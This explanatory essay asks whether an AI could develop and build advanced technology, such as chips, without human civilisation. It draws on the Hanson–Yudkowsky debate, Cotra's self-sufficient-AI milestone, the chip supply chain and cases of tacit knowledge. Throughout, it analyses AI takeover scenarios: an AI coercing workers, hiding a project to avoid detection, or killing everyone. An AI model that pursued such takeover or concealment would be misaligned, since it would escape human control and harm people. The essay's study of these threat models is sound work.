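# Could an AI develop and build advanced technology without human civilisation?

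## What exactly is said to be implausible?

Advanced technology depends on supply chains, factories, instruments and skilled people all over the world. Writers on the future of artificial intelligence (AI) have disagreed since at least the 1990s about to what extent a very capable AI could invent and build powerful new technology by itself, and whether it could keep running without people to maintain its machines. The disagreement matters mostly for arguments about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world against human wishes. In many of those arguments, the AI acquires technology that nobody else has.

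In the disputed scenario, one AI system invents and, within weeks or months, has technology that the rest of the world lacks. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), calls the fastest version "FOOM". The essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes his summary, in which the AI's rise takes weeks or hours and leaves it able to deliver quickly what would take humans decades, probably including full-scale molecular nanotechnology. Molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing, is the proposed use of machines that place atoms or molecules precisely to build products. Slower versions allow a year or two, and some leave out nanotechnology.

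The objection to all of them runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced technology needs a great many specialised inputs: materials, parts, machines and know-how.
2. Different people, firms and places hold these inputs, and nobody holds more than a small share.
3. Much of what any one party lacks it can get only by physical work, such as building, experimenting, repairing and practising. More thinking does not supply it.
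4. Therefore a single agent cannot develop and build advanced technology alone, or cannot do it fast.

As it stands, the argument assumes, without showing, that the route industry takes today is the only route to the same result, or at least the shortest. Firms use many inputs because doing so is cheap, so their use of an input does not show that it is necessary. The argument also assumes that the agent cannot use what other people hold. Google, for example, has AI chips of its own design, the Tensor Processing Units, even though it relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make them. This example comes up in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation between Ajeya Cotra of the research organisation METR and Timothy B. Lee, who writes *Understanding AI*. "Alone" can mean "without anyone's help" or "in sole control of what the help produces". The premises count much more against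 an agent that works without help than against one that directs people or buys from suppliers.

### Knowledge, labour and infrastructure

Doing without human civilisation could mean doing without human knowledge, human labour, or the infrastructure that humans have built. An agent is independent of human knowledge if it already has, or can work out, everything it needs to know. It is independent of human labour if no person has to carry, fit or mend anything for it. It is independent of human-built infrastructure if it can manage without existing mines, power stations and factories, or can replace them as they wear out.

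Suppose that an AGI (here, an AI able to do essentially all the work a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost) designs a better computer chip than any human team could. It no longer needs human knowledge for the design, but to make the chip it still needs a fab, which is a chip factory. The fab needs lithography machines, the most advanced of which print the finest patterns with extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography). It also needs the people who run it, because they know things about manufacturing that the design does not contain.

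If capable robots replaced all the staff at a chip fab, the AI would no longer need human labour on that site, but it would still rely on a building, machines and machine settings that humans had produced. Lee imagines instead that every employee of the semiconductor industry vanishes, while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs, because so much of the employees' work relied on tacit knowledge, skill that people use but have not written down and often cannot. The decades are his guess, but the case shows that a complete set of factories and billions of willing workers could still lack the knowledge needed to make chips.

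Cotra imagines the opposite case, in which an AI population depends on a small number of unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and do as the AI directs. Such an AI would not need human expertise, but it would stop without human physical labour. Lee agrees that such an arrangement would become possible a decade or more before robots could do everything cost-effectively, but he doubts that a small number of people would be enough, and he hopes that people would refuse.

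So showing that an AI can design chips, prove theorems or plan experiments does not settle whether it would have the labour and infrastructure it needs. The fact that no AI owns a chip factory also does not show that an AI lacks the knowledge to run one.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The economist Robin Hanson made an early case for interdependence in *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), arguing that futurists habitually expect too much autarky, or self-sufficiency, in future technology. Living cells make most of what they need, and small human tribes once did too. Over the last few centuries, people have given this up to specialise. A typical product now travels a long way and is made from parts that have also travelled, but the gains from specialisation have vastly outweighed the cost of transport. Hanson suspected that people still picture a future that a tribe could run because human minds were formed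 in tribes.

That diagnosis is the weaker half of the essay, since a bias among futurists does not make any particular forecast false, and Hanson notes that each side in such disputes can accuse the other of bias. The stronger half sets out three conditions for a "local singularity", in which one small group suddenly outgrows everybody else. Progress in some area of technology would have to depend only on advances in that same area, the small group would have to be able to keep producing those advances at will, and progress in that area alone would have to be enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen such a technology.

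He and Yudkowsky debated this in a series of blog posts in late 2008, which MIRI later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson's test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computing pioneer who understood as early as 1962 that computer tools could help people build better ones. In 1968 his team showed an audience the mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing. If a head start in self-improving tools could carry a small group past everyone else, Engelbart's team looked well placed to benefit, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely enough to make a tool effective, and that it also takes "thousands of small insights", which usually build up across a large community of makers and users.

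Yudkowsky did not deny that Engelbart depended on others. *Total Nano Domination* (Yudkowsky, 2008) points out that a group writing better software still has to buy its processors from Intel and its electricity from the power company, and can improve neither. A group's gains compound only through the work it does for itself. Yudkowsky concluded that the more of its own supply chain a technology "swallows", the more strongly its improvements feed back into further improvements, and the more a small lead is worth.

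Yudkowsky illustrates the point with two examples. He guesses that if a modern computer were sent back to 1950, loaded with software but with no record of later science, its owner could not take over the world with it, even if the owner were the Soviet Union, because the computing industry depends on chip factories that did not exist in 1950. If the owner instead received a nanofactory that could copy itself, along with a library of designs for it to build, they might well succeed. Hanson's own view of the first example is similar, but the two disagree over whether one project could build anything like the nanofactory. Yudkowsky grants in the same essay that it would not arrive all at once. A machine might make 25% of itself, then 50%, 90% and 99%, and still need one last expensive computer chip from outside. Engineers use the term "closure" for the fraction of its own parts, materials and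 energy that a self-copying industrial system can supply. If closure rises gradually, and in several countries at once, perhaps no one would ever get far ahead. Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology could develop this way, but he was less willing to believe it of AI, where he expected a few insights to matter more and rival projects to share less.

The argument then turned from factories to minds. In a live debate in 2011, which the book transcribes, Yudkowsky described his picture as "a brain in a box in a basement": a small team finds some deep insights and builds an AI that can reprogram itself, and the AI does the rest. He guessed that about ten major insights were missing, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred. Hanson compared this picture to Captain Nemo, who with a few companions on an island invents undersea cities and weapons that the rest of the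 world cannot match. He argued that a mind is more like New York than like a theorem. Few people would move to a better-planned city in the desert, because a city's productivity comes from the mass of particular things that people already do in it. He called this mass "content" and held that it matters more than "architecture", the overall design. Yudkowsky replied that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as humans and are better at fishing for ants, but no amount of such content has enabled them to compete with humans, whose architecture is slightly different.

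Each side can find some support in history. Hanson counts the arrival of humans, farming and industry as three great jumps in growth. Edinburgh and northern Europe led the industrial revolution without taking over everyone else, partly because they needed trading partners and partly because others could copy them. By his account, farming spread about half through farmers taking territory and half through others imitating them. When humans arrived, however, one kind of creature displaced the rest. Hanson attributes the difference to how easily know-how leaks and how much the parties need one another's products. If he is right, these precedents cannot settle how much an AI project would have to trade, because the choice of precedent depends on the answer.

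The dispute over content has also narrowed. Yudkowsky supposed in 2011 that his boxed AI would read the internet, and developers have since trained AI systems on huge amounts of human text. This largely addresses Hanson's worry that a machine in a basement would have to rediscover everything. But it doesn't provide content that nobody has put into words, or the chip factory that the computer of 1950 lacked.

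### Impossible, slow, or easy to notice

People who call the scenario implausible may mean any of several things. Almost nobody who has thought about it at length claims it is impossible. Hanson says that high levels of autarky "are not physically impossible", and that the real issue is whether the benefits would outweigh the costs. In the 2011 debate he gave Yudkowsky's scenario a small chance of being right, and thought it was worth having people work on it.

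Hanson objected mainly to the speed. He took the claim to be that an AI could go from unimportant to world-dominating in about a week. He estimated that its capability, measured by something like economic output, would have to grow by over twenty orders of magnitude, since it would start far below one human and have to surpass a world of billions. That is about 66 doublings (Hanson said sixty), or one every two and a half hours. By the figures in *Dreams of Autarky*, the world economy of the twentieth century doubled about every fifteen years.

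Yudkowsky said that this was not his view. He had in mind some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then growth of two to six orders of magnitude up to nanotechnology, and more growth after that. The argument would also work if the leap took two years rather than a week, because a processor running at two billion cycles a second gets through about 10<sup>17</sup> sequential steps in two years. The number of steps is a fair measure of how much thinking can be done in that time, but the objection's third premise is about how much can be built, which the number of steps doesn't measure.

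A project that takes two years might also be discovered. Hanson replied that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". That seems reasonable for a program on a company's servers, but less so for anything that needs mines, furnaces and a power station, which outsiders tend to notice. Physical dependence can therefore weaken the scenario even where it causes no great delay, because it makes the project easier to detect, though detection helps only if people are able and willing to act.

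### The strictest test

In January 2026, *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra 2026) proposed a milestone that excludes human help. Cotra was dissatisfied with AGI as a forecasting target because people stretch the term to fit whatever systems exist. She defines a self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems and the physical infrastructure behind them (the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers the chips, and the robots that build and maintain that industry) such that, if every human suddenly died, the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely.

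Almost all the difficulty comes from the words "keep" and "indefinitely". Just to stay running, the AIs would have to maintain, repair and eventually replace power plants and buildings. An AGI that excels at remote work could fail even at this. Better software could compress the AIs so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but only up to a point. To make more copies after that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, make it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. Further growth would use up particular materials and pollute the surroundings, so the AIs would need substitutes, which would require new science. They might also have to prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

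The AIs must also already be doing the work when humans die, not just be capable of it. If humans were still running the power stations, AIs that could run them might not manage to build the necessary robots in time. Cotra considers this requirement a merit of the definition, because she expects companies to automate their own production soon after it becomes possible. She and Lee disagree sharply about when self-sufficient AI will arrive. She thinks it is more likely than not within ten years, while his median estimate is fifty years.

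The test rules out human help after the last human dies but places few limits on help before then. A self-sufficient AI may inherit every fab that people built, and Cotra allows that it might have persuaded or coerced some of them into building what it lacked. An AI could therefore pass without ever having developed anything alone. An AI that failed could still be dangerous. If it killed everyone before reaching self-sufficiency, it would end itself too, but Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and keep firm control of it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks.

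For that reason Cotra also wants weaker milestones, above all a count of how many people the AIs still need and how skilled those people must be. In conversation with Lee, she guessed that AIs now need tens of millions of people. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, Cotra argues, a small group of willing defectors or coerced workers could be enough to sustain a takeover. Lee doubts that it would fall so far while the work remains this scattered. If a mine in Chile has one job that its robots cannot do, somebody has to be there to do it.

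## What does it take to make and run an advanced AI chip?

Lee's mine in Chile is one of thousands of sites in the supply chain. A single AI processor depends on quartz from North Carolina, crystal growers in Japan, mirrors from southern Germany, lithography machines from the Netherlands, a fab in Taiwan and memory from South Korea. A few of these have only one or two suppliers worldwide. People who doubt that an AI could manage alone tend to mention chips first, with good reason, because the supply chain is long and an AI cannot run without chips.

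### From quartz to wafer

A chip's silicon begins as quartz, which is plentiful. Producers heat the quartz with carbon in an electric arc furnace to make silicon that is about 99% pure. They turn this silicon into a volatile compound, distil it, and decompose it on hot rods, which deposits polysilicon with less than one foreign atom in a billion. Polysilicon consists of many small crystals, but chips must be made from one large crystal. Wafer makers melt the polysilicon in a crucible at about 1,420°C, touch a seed crystal to the melt, and slowly pull the seed upwards while rotating it. The silicon freezes onto the seed as a single crystal 30 centimetres across, which the makers slice into wafers and polish.

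Wafers can be made from fairly common rock, but the crucibles that hold the molten silicon require rare, high-purity quartz. The silicon slowly dissolves the crucible walls, and impurities in the walls end up in the crystal. Goodin (2026), in *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, a summary for the US Geological Survey, defines high-purity quartz as natural quartz with less than 100 parts per million of impurities. Two companies produce it around the town of Spruce Pine, North Carolina. CRU's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic* names them, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, as the only firms in the world that can make the best grades economically and in quantity. Cotra conflates the supply of crucible quartz with the supply of wafer material when she imagines robots mining high-purity quartz and making wafers out of it.

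In late September 2024, Hurricane Helene stopped quartz production at Spruce Pine. According to Project Blue's *Sibelco rushes to re-establish HPQ production*, Sibelco announced on 10 October that it was producing and shipping again, while The Quartz Corp had not yet set a date for restarting. Sibelco's stoppage of about two weeks was too short to show what would happen once stocks ran out.

Goodin gives better evidence of how strong the dependence is. Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, India and Russia also have high-purity quartz. In April 2025 China announced reserves of more than 35 million tons, although initial tests reached a purity of only 99.995% to 99.998%, compared with more than 99.999% at Spruce Pine. Quartz crystals grown in factories could also replace mined quartz, but manufacturers seldom use them because they cost about $200 a kilogram, while mined quartz sells for at most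 $12. The price would be unlikely to deter an AI that badly needed crucibles, but it would have to build the capacity to grow enough quartz. In 2025 the US imported about 70 tons of grown quartz, while US producers sold roughly 100,000 tons of the mined product.

### From wafer to data centre

A fab builds the chip on the wafer layer by layer. The *Strategic report* of ASML, the Dutch company that makes most of the industry's lithography machines, describes the cycle. One machine deposits a thin film of material on the wafer, and another coats it with a light-sensitive resist. The lithography machine projects a pattern onto the resist from a mask, a plate that carries the pattern at a larger scale. Baking and developing fix the pattern, and reactive gases etch away the material that the resist leaves exposed. Sometimes another machine fires ions into the surface to tune its electrical properties.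 Then the fab strips off the resist and begins the next layer. The process involves hundreds of steps and can take up to six months, with instruments checking the wafer along the way.

An AI processor also needs very fast memory beside it. Memory makers stack thin memory chips and connect them through tiny holes in the silicon. A packaging plant then mounts several stacks and the processor close together on a finely wired base. Server manufacturers add power converters, network links and cooling equipment, and a data-centre operator connects racks of servers to the grid.

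At most of these steps, a handful of firms do nearly all the business:

| Step | What it needs | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Crucibles | High-purity quartz | Two firms at Spruce Pine, United States |
| Polysilicon | Arc furnaces, distillation columns, deposition reactors | Wacker (Germany), Hemlock (United States), Tokuyama (Japan) |
| Wafers | Crystal pullers, saws, polishing machines | Shin-Etsu and Sumco (Japan), GlobalWafers (Taiwan), Siltronic (Germany), SK Siltron (South Korea) |
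| Resist | Coating and developing machines, light-sensitive chemicals | Tokyo Electron for the machines; mostly Japanese firms for the chemicals |
| Finest patterns | EUV scanners | ASML (Netherlands) |
| Etching | Plasma chambers, reactive gases | Lam Research and Applied Materials (United States), Tokyo Electron (Japan) |
| Deposition | Chambers that lay down films, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time | The same three, and ASM International (Netherlands) |
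| Measurement | Optical and electron-beam inspection tools | KLA (United States) and several smaller rivals |
| Running the fab | All of the above, with very pure water, gases and air | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) |
| Memory stacks | Memory fabs, stacking and bonding machines | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) |
| Packaging | Wired silicon bases, insulating film, bonding machines | TSMC for most AI processors; Ajinomoto (Japan) for most of the film |
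| Servers | Circuit boards, power supplies, cooling plates | Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron (Taiwan), with plants in several countries |

A part may have only one supplier because a second would cost too much, even if other companies could make it. ASML buys many of its parts from a single source, and says the parts for EUV machines are so complex and unusual that a second source is often "economically impractical". A buyer who did not care about profit could pay for a second source. But anyone who lost access to the only supplier of a part would have to repeat years of that supplier's development work.

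### How an EUV scanner works

ASML's EUV scanner is the hardest machine in the table to replace. Finer patterns require light of shorter wavelength. EUV machines use light at 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre), while older lithography machines use ultraviolet light at 193 nanometres or more. The older machines still print most layers, even on chips whose finest layers need EUV.

No lamp gives off useful amounts of EUV light, and no laser can produce it directly, so the scanner makes it from molten tin. ASML describes a generator that shoots droplets of the tin through a chamber at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms lose electrons. Each tin atom loses up to 13 electrons, according to Bits&Chips' *Tracing the path of light through an EUV scanner*. ZEISS's *The light behind the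 digital age* puts the plasma's temperature at about 220,000°C. The plasma gives off a burst of EUV light, and the newest commercial machines repeat the process 60,000 times a second. Flattening the droplet first increases the light and reduces the splashes of tin that can foul the chamber. heise online's *EUV Lithography* gives such contamination as one reason why EUV machines took so long to become usable in factories.

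Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so EUV machines keep the light in a vacuum and use mirrors where older machines use lenses. An ordinary mirror would absorb the light too. ZEISS, the German optics company that supplies the mirrors, coats them with up to 100 alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, each a few nanometres thick, so that the reflections from all the layers reinforce one another. Each coated mirror reflects at most 70% of the light, so less than 3% would remain after ten reflections (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028). The mirrors must also be extremely smooth. ZEISS calculates that if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be about a tenth of a millimetre.

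These losses explain why ASML spent so long on the brightness of the source. Its first prototype scanner, released in 2010, had a one-watt source, according to ASML's *Our business strategy*. The company reached 250 watts in 2018, enough for chipmakers to begin volume production at 125 wafers an hour. It demonstrated 1,000 watts in April 2025, but expects turning that into a product to take some time. Some of the gain came from understanding the plasma better, which an AI might have done sooner, but some also came from stronger lasers and faster droplet generators, which somebody had to design, build and run.

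The light reaches the mask, a mirror with the pattern on it, and a last set of mirrors projects the pattern onto the wafer at a quarter of its original size. The wafer lies on a moving table called a stage. A scanner prints one rectangle at a time, no larger than 26 by 33 millimetres, by sweeping a narrow strip of light across it. The mask has to move four times as fast as the wafer and stay exactly in step. ASML specifies 220 wafers an hour for its current standard model, which leaves about 16 seconds to print around a hundred rectangles on each wafer. Each layer must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres, and a single misplaced edge can ruin the chip. ASML's machines control this process with more than 100,000 sensors and actuators, devices that turn a control signal into movement or force.

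### The scanner's own suppliers

ASML designs and assembles the scanner but buys about 80% of its bill of materials from other companies. It has 5,100 suppliers. Some could be replaced fairly easily, but the optics come only from Carl Zeiss SMT, ZEISS's semiconductor division. ASML writes in its annual report that if Carl Zeiss SMT stopped delivering for long, "we would effectively cease to be able to conduct our business." Companies list even unlikely risks in these reports, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is not a forecast. But the wording is unusually blunt, and ASML's spending is consistent with it. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* reports that at the end of 2025 ASML had €1.91 billion in loans outstanding to Carl Zeiss SMT and had paid it another €1.19 billion in advance to secure optics.

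ZEISS has its own supply chain of more than 1,200 partners and suppliers. A standard set of its EUV optics contains over 35,000 parts. In the newest scanners, which collect light over a wider angle to print finer detail, the projection optics alone have more than 40,000 parts and weigh twelve tons, and the unit that shapes the light beforehand adds another 25,000 parts. ZEISS machines each large mirror for months. To check the result, it needs a vacuum chamber 10 metres long that weighs more than 150 tons and, by Tom's Hardware's count, has over 100,000 parts.

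TRUMPF (2025), the German firm that makes the laser, announced a new model for the next generation of scanners. The new laser has more than 450,000 parts and weighs over 20 tons. Because of suppliers like these two, ASML can increase its output only gradually, even when customers want to buy more (heise online, *Lithography systems*).

The lasers, test chambers and scanners in this supply chain all contain chips, so a fab needs machines that other fabs made possible. The industry reached this point in stages, using each generation of chips to control the machines that made the next. An AI that inherited working fabs could continue from there. One that had to start from nothing would need a cruder way to make its first chips, and might do better with a simpler kind of chip altogether. China, which cannot buy EUV scanners because of export controls, has been trying for years to build its own.

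### What a fab costs, and how long it takes

TSMC spent $40.9 billion on capital investment in 2025 (TSMC, 2026) and planned to spend between $52 billion and $56 billion in 2026, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese trade newspaper. This money is spread across many fabs. In Arizona, TSMC has committed $165 billion to a programme that includes six advanced fabs, according to Manufacturing Dive. The average price of a fab there is less than $27.5 billion, a sixth of the total, because the programme also includes packaging plants and a research centre.

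TSMC began building the first of the Arizona fabs in 2021 and started mass production there in the fourth quarter of 2024, more than three years later. The building for the second was complete at the start of 2026. According to DIGITIMES, TSMC plans to install the equipment in 2026 and start mass production in the second half of 2027. So even with the building finished and the equipment on order, TSMC allows a year or more to install the equipment and get it working.

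Some of the three years was due to TSMC's inexperience with building in Arizona. It builds faster in Taiwan, where its contractors have done the job many times. An automated builder that worked day and night might be faster still. But TSMC was copying a process that already ran elsewhere, and it had experienced staff to send over and suppliers ready to deliver. A builder without a working process, experienced staff or suppliers would have to create them first, and the Arizona dates don't show how long that would take.

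### Why almost right is not good enough

A fab can have every machine in place and still produce no working chips. Small errors can sharply reduce the yield, the share of manufactured chips that work.

Suppose that making a chip takes 1,000 steps and that one bad step ruins it. If each step succeeds 99.9% of the time, about 37% of chips will work (0.999 to the power of 1,000). At 99.99%, about 90% will work. At 99%, which would be excellent in most trades, about one chip in 23,000 will work.

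The size of the chip matters as much. Engineers often assume that fatal defects, such as a speck of dust or a broken wire, fall on the wafer at random. If a chip has area *A* and there are *D* defects per square centimetre on average, then the chance that a chip has no defect at all is

yield = exp(−*A* × *D*).

A large AI processor covers about 8 cm², close to the largest rectangle that a scanner can print at once. For a fab with 0.1 defects per cm², the exponent is −0.8 and the yield is about 45%. For a fab with 1 defect per cm², the exponent is −8 and the yield is 0.03%. A 30-centimetre wafer has room for around 60 such chips, so the first fab would get about 27 good chips from each wafer, while the second would have to process about 50 wafers to get one.

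The formula slightly underestimates yield. Real defects tend to cluster, which leaves more of the wafer clean, and designers include spare circuits so that a chip with a few faulty blocks can still be sold. Smaller chips also have much higher yields. At 1 defect per cm², a 1 cm² chip has a yield of 37%, so a fab that couldn't make large processors could still make plenty of small ones and wire them together, though the combined system would be somewhat slower and use more power.

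An AI without people would therefore have to bring the error rate down, and the question is how quickly it could do so. Firms do this by making wafers, measuring them, finding the cause of each kind of defect and adjusting the machines. Even TSMC, the most experienced firm, was still reporting "excellent progress" on the yield of its 2-nanometre process in 2025, the year mass production began. Much of this work relies on tacit knowledge. A full pass through the fab takes months, but engineers can learn sooner by inspecting wafers between steps and running short tests on a few layers. An AI might interpret the measurements much better than people do, and it could tolerate yields that would bankrupt a company. With no wages or shareholders to pay, it could run a fab productively at a yield of 37%, but at 0.03% it would waste nearly all its wafers, chemicals and machine time.

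### Keeping chips running

An AI that already has a data centre full of processors can put off making more, but it needs a constant supply of electricity. A current top-end AI processor draws a kilowatt or more, nearly all of which turns into heat, and without cooling it has to shut down within minutes. Operators carry the heat outdoors by circulating liquid through metal plates on the processors, which takes pumps, valves, filters and often a supply of water. The data centre also depends on transformers, switches, power lines and a power station, all of which have parts that wear out.

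When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia processors in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faults in the processors or their memory stacks caused 220 of them. If each of those faults had permanently disabled a processor, the cluster would have been losing about 9% of its processors a year. The true loss was probably lower, since a restart fixes some faults. Software handled nearly all of the interruptions, and Meta reported that only three needed significant manual intervention. Software could help an AI without staff keep a cluster running by routing work around dead processors, but the AI would still need a physical way to replace them.

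People disagree about how long processors last. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, puts the lifetime of graphics processors (GPUs, the most common kind of AI chip) at about five to seven years. Like Cotra, it concludes that an AI that killed everyone too soon would probably doom itself. Investors also argue about processor lifetimes, because these determine how fast technology companies must write off their spending. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, and the investor Michael Burry argued that two to three years would be more honest. Google said it still had seven- and eight-year-old AI processors in full use.

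Much of this disagreement is about when a processor stops being worth the electricity it uses. Companies retire working chips because better ones are on sale, but an AI that could get no new chips would have no reason to retire one until it failed. If 9% of its processors failed each year, the pessimistic reading of Meta's figures, it would still have half of them after seven years and about 15% after twenty. It could also strip dead servers for parts. A reader of the AI Impacts essay similarly objected that the essay overstates the difficulties because it never tries to solve them from the AI's side. But the 9% rate comes from Meta, which had power, cooling and people to do repairs. Without maintenance, a failed pump or transformer could take thousands of healthy processors out of use at once.

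The machines that make chips can last even longer if they are maintained. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past thirty years are still in use, many after refurbishment. Its EUV scanners need constant attention. ASML says its support engineers in Arizona work around the clock, handing over every twelve hours with a written report on each problem. They solve about 95% of problems locally and ask colleagues in other regions for help with the rest. The company already uses AI to predict failures and diagnose faults, but it says its newer, more complex machines, including EUV, "still rely heavily on human expertise".

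## How much of the necessary knowledge has never been written down?

Much of the human expertise that ASML's newest machines still need is tacit knowledge, which people can use but struggle to put into words. For example, most people can ride a bicycle, but hardly anyone can say how they do it. Explicit knowledge can be expressed in words, symbols or diagrams, so a stranger can store, copy and use it. An AI that has read everything published has a vast amount of explicit knowledge, but it might still be unable to run a fab if chipmaking depends on things that no one has put into words.

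Much of the knowledge such an AI lacks has been written down but is private, such as process recipes, maintenance logs and the reports that ASML's engineers write at each handover. The AI could get these documents with permission or by theft, without doing any physical work. It is harder to estimate how much knowledge it would still lack once it had them.

### The TEA laser

The best-known evidence comes from *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), which traced how physicists elsewhere learned to build a laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in early 1970. The TEA laser was a gas laser that worked at a much higher pressure than earlier ones. Its parts cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. In the summer of 1971 Collins, a sociologist, found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.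 He interviewed their members, and later those of the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded after the Canadians had all visited or telephoned a laboratory where people already knew how, or hired someone who had worked there. Of the twelve main transfers of information that Collins mapped, four involved a person moving for a long period. People often went home after a visit, built the laser, failed to make it work, and then visited or phoned again.

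The detail they had missed could be very small. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gives the example of a big capacitor. A visitor to a working laboratory would see an elaborate metal frame holding it up close to the top electrode. A builder with only the circuit diagram would naturally put such a heavy object on the bench, making the lead to the electrode too long for the laser to work. Anyone who realised that a reader would need this detail could have written it down in a sentence.

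Sometimes the experts were wrong about what mattered. One laboratory gave others the equations for the curved surface of its electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise. One group tried to meet this standard and failed. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape, and an American one had used aluminium banister rail, both with complete success. Collins reckoned that cooperation could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. But an AI willing to experiment could also have discovered by itself that banister rail worked. In the opposite and more discouraging case, another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, could not make it run or work out why, and gave up.

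Some of the gaps were deliberate. A member of the original laboratory told Collins that a published article is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A later article gave more detail, including scale drawings, manufacturers' part numbers and instructions for making a special cutting tool, but an American laboratory that set out to follow it began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances. Collins does not rule out that someone could build the laser from publications. A laboratory might reinvent it, and a British and a French group were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

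Physicists in Moscow found that a sapphire crystal, once struck, rings for far longer than anyone in the West could get it to. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) reports that about twenty years passed before others repeated the result. A Glasgow group managed it after exchange visits with the Moscow team, who hung the crystal on a silk thread greased with pig fat, a technique too fiddly to describe fully on paper. Even so, Collins suggests that scientists could help others repeat their work by adding a little more to their reports.

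Collins went further in a 2010 book. According to Taber's (2013) review, he argued that some tacit knowledge belongs to a society as a whole, and that people draw on it in ways machines cannot. Language models have weakened that claim by picking up a great deal of social context from text. It is more plausible for craft skills, an example Taber gives, because little of what technicians show one another at work reaches the internet.

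### Uninventing the bomb

If skill exists only in people, it can die with them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie and his Edinburgh colleague Graham Spinardi argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995) that nuclear weapons would, in a qualified sense, be uninvented if design work stopped and no new generation learned it from the old. The physics textbooks would survive, but a state that wanted the weapons again would have to do something closer to inventing them than to copying them.

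Some of the evidence comes from interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, which MacKenzie describes in *Knowing Machines*. The designers used very large computer programs but insisted that their work still required judgement. One had tried to write a secret textbook of weapons design and found that he could not, because the subject was "too dynamic". They said a newcomer with a suitable background in physics needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. Estimates of the number of experienced designers in the United States in the late 1980s ranged from about fifty to seventy.

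MacKenzie acknowledges that these people had a stake in the answer. They faced a possible ban on nuclear testing at the time, and the more their work depended on judgement, the stronger the case for continuing to test. He also notes that they had spent their careers on highly refined weapons, which leave less room for error than crude ones, so their testimony may exaggerate how much judgement a basic design would need.

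The other part is the history of later programmes. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the first American design from a spy, some of the best physicists in Europe, and Stalin's full support. According to Mackenzie and Spinardi's *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, it set out to copy the design and still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had needed for the original. Britain also began by copying, with several scientists who had worked on the American project, but it took longer than the Americans and ended up with a significantly different design.

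The dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because both countries had to create an industry to produce the nuclear material, and in the war-damaged Soviet Union that alone could account for much of the delay. MacKenzie also reports evidence against his own case. The first test in every later country seems to have succeeded, mostly without much personal contact with an earlier programme. The early failures came from a second American laboratory, founded in 1952, which had access to the first laboratory's documents but chose not to copy its designs.

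MacKenzie adds reservations that apply to chips as well. A newcomer learns something just from knowing that others have succeeded. It can also bring over skills from neighbouring industries, and it may find a simpler design that works well enough, just as an AI might settle for a cruder kind of chip. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of skill as one part of dismantling a weapons complex, together with the loss of materials and institutions.

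### Fogbank

Fogbank is a clearer case because the country that lost the skill was the one that had to relearn it. Fogbank is a secret material used in some American warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped, and later needed more to refurbish a warhead called the W76. By then the responsible agency had few records of the process, and almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. Fox News' *Nuclear Warhead Upgrade Delayed Government Labs Forgot How to Make Parts* reports that the agency built a new plant in Tennessee, which ran late and over budget, and tried but failed to find a substitute material. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits the US government for Congress. Its report *Nuclear Weapons* says that the agency spent $69 million on Fogbank's production problems, and that the first refurbished W76 was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008.

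Even after the engineers reconstructed the old process, the material came out wrong. They eventually found that it needed an impurity that had been present in one of the original ingredients but that modern cleaning removed. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a complete record of their knowledge would have left this out. A leftover sample of the ingredient, and somebody to analyse it, might have been more useful than the record.

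The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group in Washington, argues that the delay GAO described came from bad management rather than lost knowledge, because the agency had identified Fogbank as a major risk and then failed to act on its own plan. Both probably contributed. A better-run programme would have started sooner, but it would still have had to relearn how to make the material. In a list of questions and answers that the Center reproduces, the agency says it has produced Fogbank since the spring of 2008. American weapons laboratories have since put more effort into keeping what they know. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes how it preserves old knowledge and still draws on production records from a plant that closed long ago.

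### Copying a chip factory

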